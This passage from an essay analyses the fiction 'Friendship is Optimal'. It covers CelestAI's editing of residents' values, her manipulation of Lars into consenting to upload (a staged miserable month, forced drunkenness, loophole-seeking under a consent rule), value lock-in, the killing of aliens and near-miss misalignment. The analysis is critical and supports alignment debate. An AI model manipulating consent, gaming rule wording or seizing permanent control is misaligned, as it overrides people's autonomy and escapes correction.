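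Growth avoids the repetition. CelestAI can greatly increase a resident's intelligence and memory if that would satisfy their values, and according to TV Tropes, some residents have had this done. Anyone who wants to understand their surroundings may even need it, because Equestria eventually becomes too large for an unmodified mind to comprehend. But a mind that doubles in size every thousand years will soon have little in common with the person who uploaded. Síofra's life on Earth might become a tiny part of its memory, like one afternoon from early childhood. Growth is still the better option if the steps are small, because each version can choose the next, though the first version might not care about the last.

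### When the values change

Lars's story raises the same problem on a much shorter timescale. After a miserable first month, he asks CelestAI to make him enjoy being a pony, though according to TV Tropes he would have refused an offer to do so at the start. When he learns that it was possible all along, he complains that she should have led him to want it, then realises that she did.

CelestAI can satisfy Lars more fully by changing his world or by changing him. If the values he has after the edit count, making him easier to please is as good as giving him what he wanted, and often takes less effort. But she has failed him if the values he had before the edit count, because the Lars who arrived wanted nothing to do with ponies. Hanna's rule that residents must agree to changes stops CelestAI from editing everyone into contentment, but it doesn't determine whether she should satisfy his earlier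 values or his later ones.

Lars's later happiness can't settle whether the edit was good for him either, because any successful edit of this kind would make him happy. If an AI had made him love filing, he would be happy filing. His request is better evidence. People often want to change what they want. A smoker may want to stop craving cigarettes, and a drug that removed the craving would give the smoker what he wanted. Lars really did want to enjoy the body he was stuck with.

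The smoker, though, usually wants to quit for the sake of something they already value, such as their health. Lars asked for the edit because CelestAI had made the alternative unbearable. In a LessWrong argument about how persuading people differs from altering them, one user said that a pill that turned Gandhi into a murderer would be neither a fact nor an argument. Another replied that no pill was needed, because many people could come to enjoy killing if they were kept in the right situations for long enough. If that is right, the month changed Lars as much as the edit that ended it.

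Nozick saw that transformation was a problem for his own argument. If people refuse the experience machine because they want to be a certain way, a transformation machine could make them that way. He thought this would still leave something out, because what disturbs us about such machines is that they live our lives for us. Light Sparks can reasonably reply that, although CelestAI changed how he moves and whom he finds attractive, he still likes working things out from the beginning and does it himself. Lars has a weaker reply. As a human he cared about money, status and enjoying himself, and only the wish to enjoy himself still has much influence on how he lives. The old Lars would probably not have seen Hoppy Times as a fulfillment of his values.

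## Consent, permanent rule and the comparison with other outcomes

Lars asked CelestAI to alter his mind after a month of misery that she had arranged. She got his agreement to upload in a similar way.

### How CelestAI gets a yes

Under Hanna's rule, CelestAI can't upload people without their consent, but she can influence whether they give it. She has a strong incentive to influence them, because she can do far more for people in Equestria than on Earth.

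As an invented example, suppose a man has 50 years left on Earth and CelestAI can give him 40 points of satisfaction in each, or 2,000 in all. In Equestria she can give him 90 points a year for a million years, or 90 million. Raising the chance that he agrees to move there by 0.01 percentage points is then worth about 9,000 points, more than four times what he could get from the rest of his life on Earth. She would make those 50 years worthless to him if doing so raised the chance by that much, provided her method didn't count as coercion.

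CelestAI compares the methods she is allowed to use and picks the one most likely to work. She can choose which true facts to tell a person. She can also wait until he has had a bad week, or cause one if she has any control over how his week goes. If Hanna had banned one of these methods, CelestAI would have used the next best one.

Lars is a difficult case because he thinks the ponies are girly and cares mostly about money and status. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI forces him to come to an Equestria Experience center to talk to her, and makes him furious by calling him Hoppy Times while he is still human. An enraged restaurant owner destroys a pony statue at a center with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with the pan. Lars gets drunk at a center on a single virtual beer, and the story suggests that CelestAI put a lot of alcohol straight into his blood. When he objects that arranging events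 like this is coercion, she replies that it isn't if people become more likely to upload "by their own choices."

Other people's uploads make Lars's fortune worthless without CelestAI having to wreck the economy. Every nurse or electrician who leaves makes Earth a slightly worse place to stay, which persuades a few more people to go. One LessWrong user called this a race to the bottom. CelestAI asks each person whether they want to upload, but she never asks everyone together whether they want human society on Earth to end. Many people might have wanted to upload without wanting that society to end.

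### Could a better rule have stopped her?

Two LessWrong users argued about what limits CelestAI should face when persuading people. One thought it was fair to change people's minds by telling them facts they didn't know, pointing out conflicts among their wishes or offering a new moral argument, but unfair to hum a tune that happened to overwrite a wish somewhere in the brain. The other replied that nobody's wishes are fully consistent and that "every inconsistency is a lever," so a superintelligence could get people to agree to almost anything in small steps, using only fair arguments. This user added that banning it from hacking people wouldn't help much either, because nobody could define hacking precisely enough.

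A third user wrote a dialogue to explain why the story seemed dystopian. Its AI never lies, obeys direct orders and can't touch a man called B without his permission. It has already made a happy copy of B in a simulation, and now it wants to use B's atoms to run the copy. B orders it to stop persuading him. The AI asks if it may make a prediction instead, then tells him that copies of him may suffer unless he agrees. The case is contrived, since a decent rule would treat that as a threat, but it illustrates how an AI can obey an order to the letter and still keep pressuring someone.

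The second user is probably right that no wording of the consent rule would be enough. This is a reason to build respect for people's decisions into the AI's goal instead of adding it afterwards as a limit. A good doctor wants patients to decide well and doesn't search the consent form for loopholes. CelestAI looks for loopholes because a badly made decision to upload serves her goal as well as a careful one.

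### Is the consent worth anything?

Medical ethics usually requires that patients understand the treatment, are fit to decide and are free from undue pressure. Lars was drunk and under pressure that CelestAI had helped to create, and he didn't understand what his life as a pony would be like. TV Tropes contributors point out that most legal and ethical systems wouldn't count this as consent, but CelestAI only requires a person to say the right words.

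CelestAI's skill at persuasion also weakens the evidence that consent normally gives that people expect to be better off. If CelestAI can get a yes from 999 in every 1,000 people who would endorse uploading after careful thought, and from 999 in every 1,000 who wouldn't, an observer learns nothing from a yes about which group someone belongs to.

The rule still protects people who refuse, such as the last man on Earth. A paperclip maximiser like Clippy would have used his atoms decades earlier. But he has little besides his life, because nearly everyone else has gone. Few people can hold out as he does. Contributors to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' reactions, think CelestAI could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant they were at first.

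Some people's consent is much better than Lars's. CelestAI didn't cause the illnesses of the dying patients who were among the first to upload, and they had little to lose. But when she has arranged a healthy person's circumstances, their consent provides almost no justification for uploading them. The consent rule is still worth having, because without it she would also upload people who refuse.

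Nobody can go back, and that matters a great deal. If Lars could have returned to his body after a week, sober, his decision to stay would have counted for more than his decision to go. A comment on the LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* warns more generally that if people get power before wisdom, it is easy to wreck them just by fulfilling their preferences. The comment's example is teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they could. Residents of Equestria can do something similar when they ask CelestAI to remove their boredom, since they may never want it back.

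### Rules that nobody can change

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be corrected. William MacAskill discussed it at length in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he asked readers to imagine that an earlier age had made its values permanent. If slave-owning societies had done so, there might never have been an abolition movement.

No human has ruled permanently, partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these obstacles and keep an institution pursuing its original goals for millions of years or more. One reason they give is that digital information is easy to repair. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goal, and any given bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping in each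 copy before the next check. If the AI uses the majority value, it gets that bit wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. More copies or more frequent checks make errors much rarer.

CelestAI has already dealt with potential rivals, and she has no reason to correct herself. If she considers becoming an AI that lets people keep human bodies, she rejects the idea because her present goal requires ponies.

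### Ponies forever

Hasbro could have dropped friendship and ponies from its next product, but CelestAI will still insist on them hundreds of millions of years after Hasbro is gone.

Having to become a pony is probably a minor drawback for most residents, since CelestAI can make them comfortable in their new bodies, and someone who wants hands can learn to like hooves. The friendship requirement could be harder on some people, such as a hermit, because it seems to rule out being left alone. CelestAI would presumably have to find a friend who made solitude more satisfying, or get the hermit to ask to have that desire changed.

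In a joking LessWrong exchange in 2022, one commenter insisted that people could stay human because Hasbro's *Equestria Girls* films have humans in them. Nobody in the story can use that argument. Whether a clause about ponies allows humans depends on what Hanna wrote years earlier, and the people who have to live with it can't vote on it.

### Who counts as human

CelestAI's fixed definition of "human" does far more damage, because she destroys the intelligent aliens who don't fit it. She saves two intelligent species, ours and the six-limbed aliens, and kills at least two others. The six-limbed aliens survive because their brains happen to resemble ours, which doesn't make them more deserving of life than the others.

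Humans have often been wrong about who matters, but have sometimes corrected the mistake, as when a 19th-century parliament freed people whom an earlier one had treated as property. CelestAI can't revise her definition of who matters. She could learn everything about an alien civilisation, including its members' music and hopes, and still have no reason to spare it unless doing so satisfied somebody who met that definition.

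If the definition of "human" were vague enough for CelestAI to revise, she might decide that it covered only minds that were easy to satisfy. Because the definition is fixed, she can't exclude Lars or the last man on Earth, however inconvenient they are, but she can't add other beings either. Hanna could have made beings easy to add and hard to remove.

### Every stable future fixes something

A defender of CelestAI can reply that any good future that lasts must make some things permanent. A society that can revise everything can bring back slavery. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments to its principle of human dignity, and few people think Germany would be better off without that ban.

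This is right, but it doesn't justify what Hanna fixed. A ban on slavery leaves people free to work out what else they want, while CelestAI's goal determines what every galaxy is used for. A designer could instead fix a method and leave the answer open. Yudkowsky proposed something like this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The AI would begin by counting only humans, as CelestAI does, but it would also count aliens if the better-informed humans wanted it to. The method could therefore correct Hanna's worst mistake, though it has problems of its own, such as what to do when people still disagree after all that thinking.

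*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, gives a reason to worry about even one mistake of this kind. It argues that a future can be rich, peaceful and free and still miss most of the value it could have had, because a single moral error, such as mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly, may affect nearly everything in it. CelestAI's world risks both errors, since created ponies make up much of its population and she takes whole galaxies without considering other uses for them.

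The argument is strongest for people who think that twice as many good lives are twice as good. Someone who thinks that a few billion happy people are nearly as good as any outcome could be would see much less room for improvement in Equestria, but would still have to account for the harm to the aliens.

### Better than what?

Many readers who seem to disagree about CelestAI are comparing her world with different things. Gwern reports in *MLP* that the typical reaction is that Equestria would be hell but better than today's world. Presumably it is hell compared with what a reader would hope for from a superintelligence, but better than a world with cancer and war. Someone with this view could choose either "utopia" or "dystopia" without changing their mind about the story, so Gwern's even split may overstate how much readers disagree.

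A commenter on the dialogue about B would choose the story's world over the present one, because it preserves a lot of value and most people in it seem satisfied. The commenter added that this didn't make it the best possible world, and suggested dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia" altogether. The dialogue's author agreed, but still thought the ending was bad and that the characters had been lucky to avoid something worse.

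Other readers compare CelestAI with the AI they expect to get. In the 2022 exchange, iceman joked that CelestAI was more likely than Clippy because people on the internet talk more about ponies than about paperclips. A user called jbash answered more seriously, "I could live with CelestAI", and doubted that the most likely outcome would be as good. Another LessWrong user thought that people should probably aim for something like the story's ending, since advanced AI was more or less inevitable and much worse outcomes were possible. This is a stronger claim than jbash's, because a person can be relieved to get CelestAI and still think it would be foolish to build her on purpose.

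In a 2016 post, the Eldraeverse's author judges the story by both standards, and is pleased with CelestAI as an accident but unimpressed by her design. Compared with everyone else who tries to build a godlike AI, the humans in the story are "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky", because most of them survive as recognisable minds and get what they value. The Eldraeverse has its own godlike AI, the Transcend, which would also be willing to satisfy people through friendship and ponies if that suited them, but with tighter consent rules and ethical limits.

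In *Varieties of Doom*, JDP calls the story "quasi-utopian" and discusses it under the mildest of seven kinds of AI doom. But JDP also describes a resident as "a wisp in the mind of God", which sounds much less mild.

All these verdicts assume that uploaded people survive. Some LessWrong readers think they don't, and one wrote that destructive uploads are "murder and/or suicide." On this view, David is dead and Light Sparks is a new person with his memories. Another reader compared uploading to going to sleep and waking up. The first reader replied that it would be like never waking, while somebody else woke up instead. For anyone who agrees with the first reader, CelestAI has killed almost everyone who trusted her and replaced them with happy new people.

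### Near misses and paperclips

CelestAI is a near miss, an AI whose goal is close to what people want but wrong in some respect. One LessWrong commenter doubted that this was very worrying, because people's values differ and "we are all near misses to each other." But people with slightly different values have to bargain with each other and none of them controls a galaxy, whereas CelestAI doesn't have to bargain with anyone once she has won.

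Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, argued in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018) that a near miss could be worse than a complete miss. A paperclip maximiser has little reason to keep people around. An AI that is almost right does keep them around, and if it is wrong about what is good for them, they may suffer for as long as it runs. Hanna's mistakes turned out fairly well for humans. Had she told CelestAI to satisfy people through competition and ponies, the residents might have been worse off than the last man on Earth.

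### A worked example

Suppose, using invented values, that extinction is worth 0, CelestAI's world 5 and the best possible future 100. Humanity can either accept CelestAI's world for certain or refuse it and gamble, with probability *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise. The gamble is worth 100 × *p* on average, so accepting is the better choice only if *p* is below 5%. At 20%, for example, the gamble is worth 20 and people should refuse CelestAI's world.

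The result depends heavily on the score of 5 for Equestria. A reader who thinks Equestria is half as good as the best future would give it 50, and would accept CelestAI unless the chance of the best future was above 50%. Two readers who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore make opposite choices.

The example also leaves out every outcome between extinction and the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an illustration in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but reaches only a tenth of the value it could. On the scale used here, that has an expected value of 8 (80% of 10), which is still higher than CelestAI's score even though the best future never happens. Saying that Equestria is better than today has the same problem, because the present world isn't a final outcome, and people who accepted CelestAI would give up whatever the world might have become.

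Outcomes worse than extinction, however, favor CelestAI. A gamble with a 10% chance of the best future is worth 10 points on average. If it also carries a 1% chance of the sort of near miss that Tomasik fears, and that outcome is worth −1,000, the average falls to zero and CelestAI is again the better choice. Averaging also treats a small chance of something wonderful as equal to a certainty of something modest. A cautious person might prefer the certainty and accept CelestAI even if the chance of the best future were well above 5%.

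Finally, a score of zero for human extinction doesn't account for other life in the universe. Suppose CelestAI destroys aliens worth 10 points, so that her world falls from 5 to −5. If humans would otherwise die out in a plague, the aliens would live, and the plague would be the better outcome. If the alternative is a paperclip maximiser, the aliens die either way, so both scores fall by 10 and CelestAI's world is still 5 points ahead.
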